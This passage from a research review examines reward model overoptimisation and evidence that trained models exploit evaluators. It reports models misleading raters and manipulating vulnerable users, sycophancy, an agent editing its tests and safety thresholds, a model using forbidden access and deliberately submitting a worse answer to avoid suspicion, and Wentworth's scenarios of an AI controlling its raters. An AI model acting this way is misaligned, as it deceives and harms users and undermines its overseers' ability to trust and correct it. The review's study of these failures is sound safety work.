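In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the same rise and fall in language models. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the ground truth. They used this "gold" model to label pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. Then they optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked its score according to the gold model.

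They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence from the starting model, in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. For best-of-n sampling this is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 nats for the best of 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, two formulas fitted the gold score R:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

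Here α and β are constants fitted to each reward model, and this β is unrelated to the size of the KL penalty. The α term describes the early gain and the β term the later loss. In the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. In the second, it returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, or 7.4 times the KL divergence. Beyond those points, the policy is worse than the model it started from.

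Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so the gold score fell more slowly. More training data also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. The gold score peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not overoptimise faster. This is some evidence against the idea that more capable models find a reward's faults sooner, but Gao and colleagues tested only two sizes, and they warn that models able to manipulate a reward deliberately might not follow this pattern.

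Random error alone cannot produce this decline. If the proxy score equals true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, and both average zero, then the expected true value of an output that scores s is

s × (variance of true value) / (variance of true value + variance of noise)

With equal variances, an output that scores 4 has an expected true value of 2. The score is too high on average, but a higher score still means a higher expected true value. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to proxies that fail on outputs unlike their training data. For example, a proxy might learn that longer answers are better, because that was true in all its training examples, and continue to reward length after it stops helping.

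The experiment is seriously limited as evidence for item 20 because the gold model had itself learned from human ratings, so it probably overrates some of the same outputs that people do. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a proxy and its labels, and they describe the further gap between labels and what people really want as the main thing their study leaves out. Their curves therefore show what happens when an imperfect reward is optimised, but not how imperfect human ratings are.

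Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons, so they have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same formula still describes how the quality of the resulting policies, measured by GPT-4's preferences, rises and falls. Correcting for length during training did not prevent the decline.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, the largest possible gain is

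σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true values, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The formula makes intuitive sense because the best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about σ√(2 ln n) above the average. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M responses, so optimising further is like choosing among responses that nobody has compared.

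The gain therefore grows slowly with data. Once data is the limit, doubling the gain requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly the fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 comparisons would need about a trillion. A tenfold increase in data justifies only about 2.3 more nats of optimisation. The predicted dependence on data closely matched the results of experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. In these experiments too, the labels came from the standard that defined success, so Aouad and colleagues did not test errors that most raters share. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) considers how to use a limited number of gold labels to repair a proxy before optimising it, and finds that which outputs are labelled affects how much value is lost.

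### When a KL penalty is enough

With a KL penalty of size β, the ideal policy's probability for each output is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. In the example of the fooled raters, a penalty of 2 gives a policy that fools them in 1.7% of its outputs and has an average true value of 0.4. The figures are 20% and −0.2 with a penalty of 1, and 96% and −4.7 with a penalty of 0.5. A strong penalty helps, but the developer has to choose its size without seeing the true values. In their main setting, Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like stopping early and gave no better quality at a given KL divergence, though they thought this might depend on the details of training.

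In the example, honest outputs follow a bell curve, which has no upper limit, so about one in a billion has a true value above 6. With ten billion outputs to choose from, the highest-scoring one would almost certainly be one of these, and true value would recover to above 6. The result of extreme optimisation depends on whether very high scores come mostly from very good outputs or from very large errors.

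Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study the general case in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is true value and X is the error, and ask how quickly the probability of extreme values falls as those values get more extreme. It falls at least as fast as some exponential curve in a light-tailed distribution, such as the bell curve, and more slowly than any exponential curve in a heavy-tailed one.

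If scores are heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score while its KL divergence from the original policy stays close to zero. Suppose the original policy's chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 to 1% adds at least 10 to the average and requires a KL divergence of about 0.15 nats. Raising the chance of a score above one million to one in 100,000 also adds at least 10, but requires only about 0.0003 nats. If large errors produce these scores, the average score can grow without limit while the policy behaves almost exactly as before and true value hardly changes. With a light tail, where the chance of a score above t is e^(−t), each of these changes would require about 10 nats.

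Kwa and colleagues call the heavy-tailed result catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. "Catastrophic" means only that the policy ends up no better than the starting model. If error and true value are independent and both light-tailed, and true value has no upper limit, then true value instead grows without limit as the penalty shrinks.

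They tested two public reward models, whose scores appeared to be light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but the starting model was extraordinarily unlikely to produce the best one they found. A policy that used this input 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the starting model and gain less than 0.03 in average score. This suggests that heavy tails are not the usual problem in current reward models, although the search covered only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

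Light tails should then have prevented the decline that Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues think it happened because error and true value are not independent, and they give an example. Suppose true value is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raters perfectly score outputs with a true value above 1 or below −1, but their ratings of the mediocre outputs in between have random, light-tailed errors with a standard deviation of 2. These errors average zero at every level of true value. Yet nearly all the very high scores go to mediocre outputs, and under strong optimisation the average true value falls back to 0.

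The errors in item 20 also depend on the output, since people make them in describable kinds of cases. One commenter on the Tyre–Wentworth dialogue objected to writing the score as true value plus error, because this assumes that true value is part of the score for every output. If a reward tracks true value only on familiar outputs, the "error" on other outputs is just the difference between the score and the true value. Kwa replied that the formula is natural when the reward omits some things people value or adds some that only trick the overseer, but agreed that independence is a very strong assumption.

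*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) reviews results for several families of distributions. Optimisation stays useful while true value has the heavier tail, but becomes useless and eventually harmful as the tail of the error gets heavier. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which limits how much weight a policy can give to extreme scores. For a wide class of heavy tails, this stops the score from growing without limit. Neither this penalty nor a cap on the ratings would remove the problem in the example, where fooled raters only ever give a 6.

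### From lower quality to death

The worst output in that example is worth −5. A chatbot that produced such outputs would be a bad product, but it need not kill anyone. The lethal version of premise 3 requires a system that acts in the world and is rewarded based on what happens there.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. This raises both the reward and the risk of a disastrous blackout. An agent that acted at random could hardly do this, because it would struggle to get a single code change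 accepted.

Their theorem concerns how much information a reward must contain to be safe. They compare two kinds of failure. A robot with an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but does little damage. A superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward rearranges the world to suit that reward, and almost no such arrangement is any good for people. Marklund and colleagues call a result catastrophic if it falls below a safety threshold between these two levels. To stay above the threshold, the reward must satisfy

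information about people's preferences ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ u)

Here v is the safety threshold, u is slightly above the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward, and D is the KL divergence between two biased coins that land heads with probabilities v and u. The highest chance that any outcome named in advance will be achievable is p. This chance matters because the designer doesn't know which outcomes the agent will be able to achieve, so the reward must be right about a great many of them.

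If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the reward needs at least four billion bits. A comparison between two outputs provides at most one bit, so raters would have to make at least four billion comparisons.

The theorem's weak point is its assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are related, and someone who objects to one poison will object to the rest. Marklund and colleagues prove a similar bound for outcomes that fall into groups of equal value, and argue that the groups may be as hard to achieve as single outcomes, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work. A reward model built on a language model also starts with a great deal of information about what people want that did not come from raters' comparisons. The theorem is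 best understood as a precise account of how competence could turn a faulty reward into a disaster, and its bound may not hold where these assumptions fail. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition, limited optimisation can do better than none, even when the reward contains little information.

Wentworth describes a more specific path to death, in which the AI comes to aim at the rating process. Suppose training produces an AI that plans towards some concept in its own model of the world. It may well have a concept of human happiness much like ours, and it will also have a concept of whatever produces the ratings. Aiming at either concept leads to the same action when raters judge correctly, but when they make a mistake, an AI that aims at ratings gets more reward than one that aims at happiness. Raters' ordinary errors therefore lead training to favour the AI that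 aims at ratings.

What the AI does once it is free to act depends on what exactly its concept of the rating process refers to, and Wentworth gives three possibilities:

- It refers to a hypothetical person who looks at a few snapshots of the world. The AI perfects what the cameras would see and uses everything else for that purpose.
- It refers to the actual raters. The AI locks them into mechanical suits that make their fingers press the thumbs-up button for ever.
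- It refers to the record of the ratings. The AI takes over the software and fills the database with thumbs-up entries, which Wentworth considers the luckier case.

Only the first of these exploits what raters fail to see. In the other two, the AI has taken control of the raters or their records, so it no longer needs the raters to make mistakes, which is the problem in item 18. Rating errors contribute earlier, by giving the AI a reason to care about ratings instead of people.

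Tyre objected that training would penalise such acts. Developers could put the AI in simulations where it could lock up simulated raters, and give any attempt a terrible score. Wentworth replied that an AI with an accurate model of its training would know that real people outside the simulation produce the ratings. It would leave the simulated raters alone because the real ones would otherwise give it a low score, and training would reinforce that reasoning. Outside the simulation, the same reasoning would lead it to lock up the real raters. Wentworth added that this requires no deliberate deception and no planning beyond the current episode.

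This reply works only if the AI has learned to aim at the ratings of real people. Tyre suggested that an AI might learn simpler rules first, because early in training it has no detailed model of who rates it, and "don't hurt the humans" is easier to learn. But Tyre also recognised that this depends on the AI generalising by the right amount. If it generalises too little, it learns not to stab people with pine-handled knives but doesn't learn that the same applies to birch-handled ones. If it generalises too far, it learns "avoid whatever the raters would mark down" instead of "violating people's bodily autonomy is bad".

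Wentworth thinks a more generally intelligent AI must rely more on modelling the world and searching for plans, and less on fixed habits of this kind. Tyre was unsure, because GPT-4 already seemed fairly general but was probably closer to a collection of overlapping rules of thumb. Tyre eventually accepted the argument as a good guess about superintelligent systems, but expected the reality to be surprising. Wentworth grants that item 20 could be true even if training an AI on examples of happy people simply works. The item describes what happens if an AI optimises hard for ratings, but doesn't address whether training produces such an AI.

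### Whether trained models maximise ratings

In 2022 Alex Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning usually will not produce a reward optimizer, which Turner defines as an agent that reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. If eating pizza normally brings a reward, such an agent would choose the reward signal and no pizza over the pizza and no signal. Turner's reason is that reward only strengthens whatever computations led to it. A model rewarded for helpful answers becomes more likely to give them, but it need not represent the reward at all, let alone pursue it. On this view, Wentworth's second example assumes a motive that we have no particular reason to expect training to create.

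In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the argument to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and do not plan with a model of the world. RLHF has mostly used these methods. The game-playing system AlphaZero, by contrast, searches ahead for moves with a high predicted value, so maximising is part of its design. The LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites an argument by the writer Gwern that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

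Turner has also become somewhat less confident. The original essay argued that an agent would learn about reward too late for reward to become its main goal. But language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen existing reward-seeking thoughts. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not produce a reward optimizer by itself, and distinguishes being a reward optimizer from finding unintended ways to score well, which models clearly do.

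That distinction separates the two versions of premise 3. In best-of-n sampling, the language model has no goals and may never have been trained on ratings. All the maximising comes from the developer's selection, yet true value still falls to −5. Reinforcement learning can likewise make outputs that fool raters more likely without giving the model any goal concerning raters. Turner's objection therefore leaves intact the milder version, in which ratings improve while quality declines, but it is a serious problem for the lethal version, which requires a system that represents the rating process and acts to control it.

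In Zack Davis's LessWrong dialogue about bribing raters, the optimist makes a different objection. Language models get most of their abilities from predicting human text. RLHF then adjusts them slightly, and the KL penalty keeps them close to where they started. A model that began to threaten or bribe its raters would have moved far from ordinary behaviour. The optimist also cites a summarisation experiment in which people's approval rose and then fell as developers weakened the penalty, which suggests that a suitable penalty protects quality.

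Wentworth, writing as the pessimist, objected that the experiment measured success by people's approval, so it could not detect summaries that fooled them. He also treated bribes and threats as stand-ins for subtler methods that work better. He recalled a Boy Scout exercise in which each person had to get a partner to open a closed fist. Threats and empty promises failed. One person succeeded by handing over a dollar, and Wentworth succeeded by tricking his partner into thinking the exercise had ended.

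Another reply is that the KL penalty punishes a policy for doing things that the starting model would almost never do. But human text is full of flattery, false confidence, threats and promises, so a model trained on it produces them fairly often. If the starting model uses some manipulative move in one response in 1,000, a policy that used it in every response would have moved only about 6.9 nats, slightly further than choosing the best of 1,000 samples would move it. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* notes that one current training library uses a fixed penalty of 0.05. At that rate, the change would lower the reward by about a third of a point.

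Some evidence supports Davis's general picture. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) found in *RL's Razor* that when many policies can solve a new task, reinforcement learning that trains on a model's own outputs tends to find one close to the starting model. This makes bizarre strategies less likely, but the closest policy that earns a high rating is not always an honest one. Suppose a model solves a hard problem correctly once in 100,000 attempts, and once in 100 attempts writes a wrong solution that raters accept. Always giving the correct solution would require a KL divergence of about 11.5 nats from the starting model, while always giving the convincing wrong one would require only 4.6. If raters score the two equally, the KL penalty favours the wrong solution.

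## Evidence that trained models exploit evaluators' mistakes

The convincing wrong solution in that example is invented. Finding a real one requires distinguishing two ways of earning a high score that look alike in a training curve. In the first, a policy produces outputs that any person would reject. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a summarising model that researchers rewarded for ROUGE, a measure of how much wording a summary shares with a reference text. The model exploited the formula and scored well with barely readable summaries. In the second, which is the subject of item 20, a person looks at the output and wrongly approves it. These cases are harder to document, because somebody has to know the right answer by a better method than the rating.

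The best-known early case is a simulated robot hand trained on human comparisons of clips. Evaluators favoured clips in which the hand seemed to be grasping an object, so the policy learned to put the hand between the camera and the object instead of grasping it. OpenAI described the case in 2017 in *Learning from human preferences*, a post announcing the work of Christiano and colleagues.

Geometry helps explain why training would produce this trick. A flat image shows little depth, so a hand anywhere along the line from the camera to the object looks much the same, but it can grasp the object only when it reaches it. A hand moving at random will reach a position that looks right long before it grasps anything. Once evaluators prefer clips showing such a position, training makes it more common.

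The policy exploited both the evaluators and the reward model fitted to their choices. The reward model correctly predicted that the evaluators would approve, but they were wrong to approve. Their mistake came from ignorance, since they could have learned little about depth by looking harder at the same view. OpenAI addressed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made distance easier to judge. The case is weak evidence because OpenAI gave no error rate and did not report how often the trick appeared. It does show that a policy can fool people without representing them at all.

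### Approval that rises without correctness

Wen and colleagues looked for the same effect in language models and measured it against gold labels. They distinguish three rewards:

- The oracle reward is what developers really want, in this case a correct answer.
- The human reward is the verdict of people who check the output in limited time.
- The training reward is a cheap automatic substitute for the human reward, and the only one of the three that the policy is trained on.

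The ROUGE summariser's training reward rose, but its human reward did not. Item 20 predicts a worse failure, in which the training reward and the human reward both rise while the oracle reward stays flat or falls.

The first task used QuALITY, a set of questions about passages of about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 3,700 words. The model had to choose between two answers and argue for its choice. The second task used APPS, a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct if it passed all the tests for its problem. Both policies had about 7 billion parameters.

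Wen and colleagues used two reward models for the question-answering task, one fitted to the verdicts of people who had judged similar arguments in an earlier study and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model for the programming task. A pilot study showed that their evaluators mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded the policy for passing the two easiest tests of each problem. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with evaluators' verdicts, nearly as high as the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63).

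Once the model had been trained, 35 people recruited through the freelance site Upwork judged the answers, and 10 engineering and computer science students judged the programs. They had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and earned more for correct verdicts. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Training reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
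|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, earlier judges' verdicts | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three settings. The last column covers only problems that the model got wrong both before and after training, so it compares failures on the same problems. The rate in that column rose by about 24 points for the questions and 18 for the programs. In the first row, evaluators choosing between two answers were wrong 58.5% of the time after training, which is worse than random guessing.

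The evaluators' comments suggest how this happened. Models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but what they invented before was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, while what they invented after persuaded people. Their arguments for wrong answers also became more consistent, whereas before RLHF a model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other.

The programs changed similarly, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. This made them hard to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own tests. Incorrect programs could then pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, even though the policy had never seen them. In one example, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier model's passed 58.3%, but the evaluator found a fault only in the earlier model's program.

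Wen and colleagues ruled out some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more mistakes after training, depending on the setting, so the result was not due to a few gullible people. Evaluators also spent slightly longer on the later programs than on the earlier ones. When the researchers trained on the oracle reward instead, correctness improved and the model misled people far less often when it was wrong. The programming result is statistically the weakest, with ten evaluators and a p-value of 0.049.

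This evidence suggests that the policies exploited both the training reward and the human evaluators. Their methods worked even though these evaluators had contributed nothing to training. In the programming task, however, the researchers wrote the flaw into the reward after watching how people check code. That task shows that a policy trained to pass shallow checks gets better at passing the shallow checks people do, but it does not test premise 2, that a reward model learns errors from ratings.

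### What the reward model could not see

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code behind these results. They had planned to build on the study but became suspicious when each of their own copies of the policy gave one letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. The pre-RLHF model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B 88.5% of the time.

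Chandna and colleagues found two problems in the question task. First, during training, both reward models received the question, the two answers and the policy's argument but not the story, so neither could check the argument against the text. Second, the policy itself received only about the first 480 tokens of the story, less than a tenth of an average passage. GPT-4o, which they used to check the shortened passages, judged that about 88% did not contain enough to settle the question.

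If that estimate is right, correctness had almost no room to rise. A policy that answered perfectly whenever it had enough text, and guessed the rest of the time, would score about

0.12 × 100% + 0.88 × 50% = 56%

The original policy scored about 52% before RLHF and about 50% after. The reward model could not distinguish true arguments from false ones that read equally well, so training could do little except make arguments more persuasive.

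Chandna and colleagues then repaired the setting that used Chatbot Arena votes. They gave both the policy and the reward model the full story, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can handle much longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. They also changed the reward model's prompt to mark which quotations appeared in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward also rose.

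In another run, the critics again left out the text that was missing from the original experiment, while keeping the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as expected, yet the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. In their summary, the critics attribute that pattern entirely to the missing text, but this run suggests that the older model or its prompts also mattered. Their definition of reward hacking is also narrow. It excludes a policy whose reward rises while its accuracy stays flat, although such a policy may still have learned to persuade.

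They did not repeat the human study in any setting. They also did not retrain the policy for programming or for the other question setting, even though the reward model in that question setting had also learned from examples without the story. In the programming task, they found that the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. They said they would be somewhat surprised if this accounted for most of the programming result.

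Wen and colleagues replied that the reward models' flaws were part of the design. Hiding the story was meant to simulate people who lack the time to check every claim against a long document. They said they had not prompted the policy to deceive, shown it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded deception. They added that common training software shortens texts, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long ones. They accepted that whether a behaviour counts as intended is a matter of degree.

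The dispute is partly about which raters the experiment should represent. A rater with three minutes can read perhaps a fifth of a QuALITY passage, so a reward model given none of the passage has too little information, and one given all of it has more than most raters. The repaired run shows that ordinary RLHF can teach accuracy when the reward can detect it, but not what happens when a rater sees only some of the evidence, which is the usual situation and the one where item 20 is in doubt.

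Shortening the policy's own text is harder to defend as a simulation of human weakness, because it leaves the policy no way to be right. People really did accept more wrong answers, so the measurements of human judgement remain valid. But the policies were trained with little reward for honesty, so the 24-point rise is a poor estimate of the effect in ordinary products.

### When the user is the rater

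Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in products trained on feedback from users. They have doubts about feedback from paid annotators. Annotators follow written instructions, usually judge replies to other people's questions and have no personal stake in them. Users judge replies to their own questions, often while upset or hoping for a particular answer, and the conversation may contain many clues to what they want to hear. Chatbot Arena falls in between, since its voters are users but compare two models side by side.

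In an earlier paper, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams, Carroll and others trained language models, mainly an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, on ratings from users simulated by another language model. The simulated users sought emotional support, help with bookings, advice about risky actions, or discussion of politics.

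The models learned to seek approval in harmful ways. A model might tell a user that a failed booking had succeeded. In one widely reported exchange, a model urged a fictional recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through a week of work.

The researchers then made only 2% of the simulated users vulnerable to manipulation. The models learned to recognise these users from the conversation and manipulate them, while behaving properly with everyone else. If manipulation raises a vulnerable user's rating by 1 point and lowers any other user's by 1, manipulating everyone lowers the average rating by 0.96 points (0.02 − 0.98). Manipulating only the vulnerable users raises it by 0.02, and no user's rating falls. A developer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of seeing no vulnerable user.

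A single reward model for everyone could penalise this behaviour if most annotators disliked it. Ratings from individual users don't provide this protection, because the people who would object never see the conversation. Williams and colleagues tried mixing in ordinary safety training and using another language model to remove problematic outputs from the training data. Each helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler manipulation.

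These policies exploited simulated users, and the researchers designed certain characters to reward manipulation. The study shows that training can teach a policy to find and target such a weakness even when it is rare, but it does not estimate how many real users would reward the same behaviour.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and users soon noticed that the model praised almost anything they wrote. It also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It described what happened in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

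The update combined several changes, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also believed that the user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because they can favour agreeable replies.

A small invented example shows how an added signal can have this effect without being very strong. Suppose the main signal lowers the score of a flattering reply by 1 point and user ratings raise it by 2. If the main signal has 80% of the weight, flattery changes the total by

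0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 2 = −0.4

so training discourages it. If the main signal's weight falls to 60%, the total becomes +0.2 and training encourages it. Neither signal has changed its view of flattery.

The new model did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and the small share of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation specifically for sycophancy. The company released the model because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Like the new reward signal, the user trial largely measured whether people liked the replies, so it was poorly suited to finding a fault that users like.

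The episode is good evidence that optimising a model for users' approval can go wrong in a real product, but it gives little indication of the effect's size. OpenAI published no rates of sycophancy from before and after the update, and no experiment that removed the user ratings but kept the other changes. It also suspected that memory, which carries information between conversations, made the sycophancy worse in some cases. The model probably exploited users' liking for agreement as well as whatever reward signal OpenAI had fitted to their ratings.

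The users who gave a thumbs-up may not all have made an error, and the rating alone doesn't show which of them did. Someone who approves of a compliment may have enjoyed it, and the rating accurately reflects that. Someone who approves of advice to stop taking a medicine has more plausibly made a mistake, because they would withdraw their approval if they learned what the advice could do to them.

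### Models that follow their grader

None of these cases requires a model to know that anyone is rating it. Turner's objection to the lethal version of premise 3 was that training on rewards need not produce a model that aims at them. Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, tried to measure something close to whether a model aims at rewards. They report their results in Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, and in a longer paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

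They define reward-seeking as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Their experiments use a program, not a person, to grade code. A model that seeks its grader's reward and one that follows its developers' intent behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the researchers created cases where the grader rewards something else.

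They did this by changing what the model believed. They wrote thousands of synthetic documents, such as news articles and meeting transcripts, in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared how often each used a given style:

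grader gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the grader prefers the alternative

A model that follows users should have a negative gap, and a model that ignores both should have a gap near zero.

The documents had to include both preferences because, in early trials that described only one authority, models often inferred that the others wanted the same thing. A model might then adopt the grader's style to please users. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise a test and choose whatever it thought the testers wanted.

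They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Results for comparisons without the grader, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, changed much less. Training therefore seems to have increased attention to the grader in particular rather than obedience in general.

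A second experiment used honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found it could not finish the task without it. When the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, a late version of the model broke its promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% when the preferences were reversed. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 units on the Bradley–Terry scale.

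The 87% figure is close to the rate at which the late version broke promises before it had read any of the documents. Learning that the grader rewards task completion therefore changed its behaviour very little. The gap is large because the model became much more honest when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. This still supports the researchers' main point, since the model's honesty depended on what it thought would be rewarded, but it does not show that the documents taught an otherwise honest model to break promises.

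To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a known authority. On short programming tasks, the method identified the correct authority for all three. They also tested a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had trained to cheat on tests. Its average grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the same model without that training. The gap changed much less in a second model trained to cheat.

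The results apply to coding tasks and to unreleased versions of o3, and the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The documents about graders might also have differed from the others in some way that the researchers did not control for. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, so it does not overturn the o3 result, but it does suggest that such training does not always produce reward-seeking.

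The o3 experiments bear on Wentworth's path to disaster, which requires a model that represents whatever produces its rewards and acts accordingly, but they did not test whether a model exploits anyone's mistakes. The late versions of o3 met part of Wentworth's description, and could do so without meeting Turner's stricter definition of a reward optimizer. The researchers also do not distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding further training.

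Højmark and colleagues summarise several related signs in more recent models, drawn from system cards, the documents that developers publish about a model's abilities and risks. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that it was aware of a grader, counting only episodes in which the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. In Claude Fable 5, internal signals separated environments that were easier to exploit from harder ones, and the separation grew during training. When researchers suppressed or altered the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell.

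Claude Mythos came closer to deceiving a person when it gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Unlike the robot hand, which fooled people by an accident of geometry, this model considered what a human reviewer might notice. This is a single incident, and it is unclear from the account whether anyone was fooled.

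Current models differ in how often they cheat. Cawley (2026) reports in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. A model that rarely cheats on tasks may still give answers that sound better than they are.

### Why training spreads such behaviour

A behaviour can become more common during training even if no rater or grader favours it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. In its simplest form,

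change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) / average of w

Here z measures the trait in an output, w is the factor by which training multiplies that output's probability, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if outputs with more of the trait tend to gain probability.

Suppose half of a model's answers sound confident, and a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor w, which is 1.2 for confident answers and 0.8 for the others. The covariance between w and confidence is 0.1, the average of w is 1, and the share of confident answers rises from 50% to 60%. The result is the same whether raters wrongly favoured confidence or the confident answers happened to be more accurate. In a simple simulation that rewarded only a hidden quality, a trait that correlated with quality increased although it was not part of the reward. A trait that appeared in no output could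 not increase.

A change in a model's behavior during RLHF is not enough to show that raters made a systematic error. If answers get longer, more confident or more flattering, raters may have made such an error, or the trait may have accompanied something they were right to reward. Wen and colleagues could distinguish these cases because they had gold labels. OpenAI had no comparable labels for most of what people discuss with ChatGPT.

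Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) proposes a more general theory. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the separate pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. The researchers tested it on several kinds of training. They aim to find which pressures spread misaligned traits, so that developers can act on the cause.

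One such pressure may be the variety of the training tasks. An earlier essay, *Physics of RL*, uses a toy model to explore the hypothesis that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. Suppose a run has 1,000 updates spread evenly over 10 kinds of task. Training can strengthen a habit that works on only one kind in about 100 of those updates, but it can strengthen a habit of working out what the grader wants in all 1,000. With 100 kinds of task, the narrow habit gets only about 10 updates. In the toy model, reward-seeking can win even if it is very rare at the start, provided the training is varied enough. The boundary between the cases where it wins and the cases where it doesn't is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. If the hypothesis holds, varying the training tasks, which is the usual remedy for a model that has learned a narrow trick, makes reward-seeking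 more likely.

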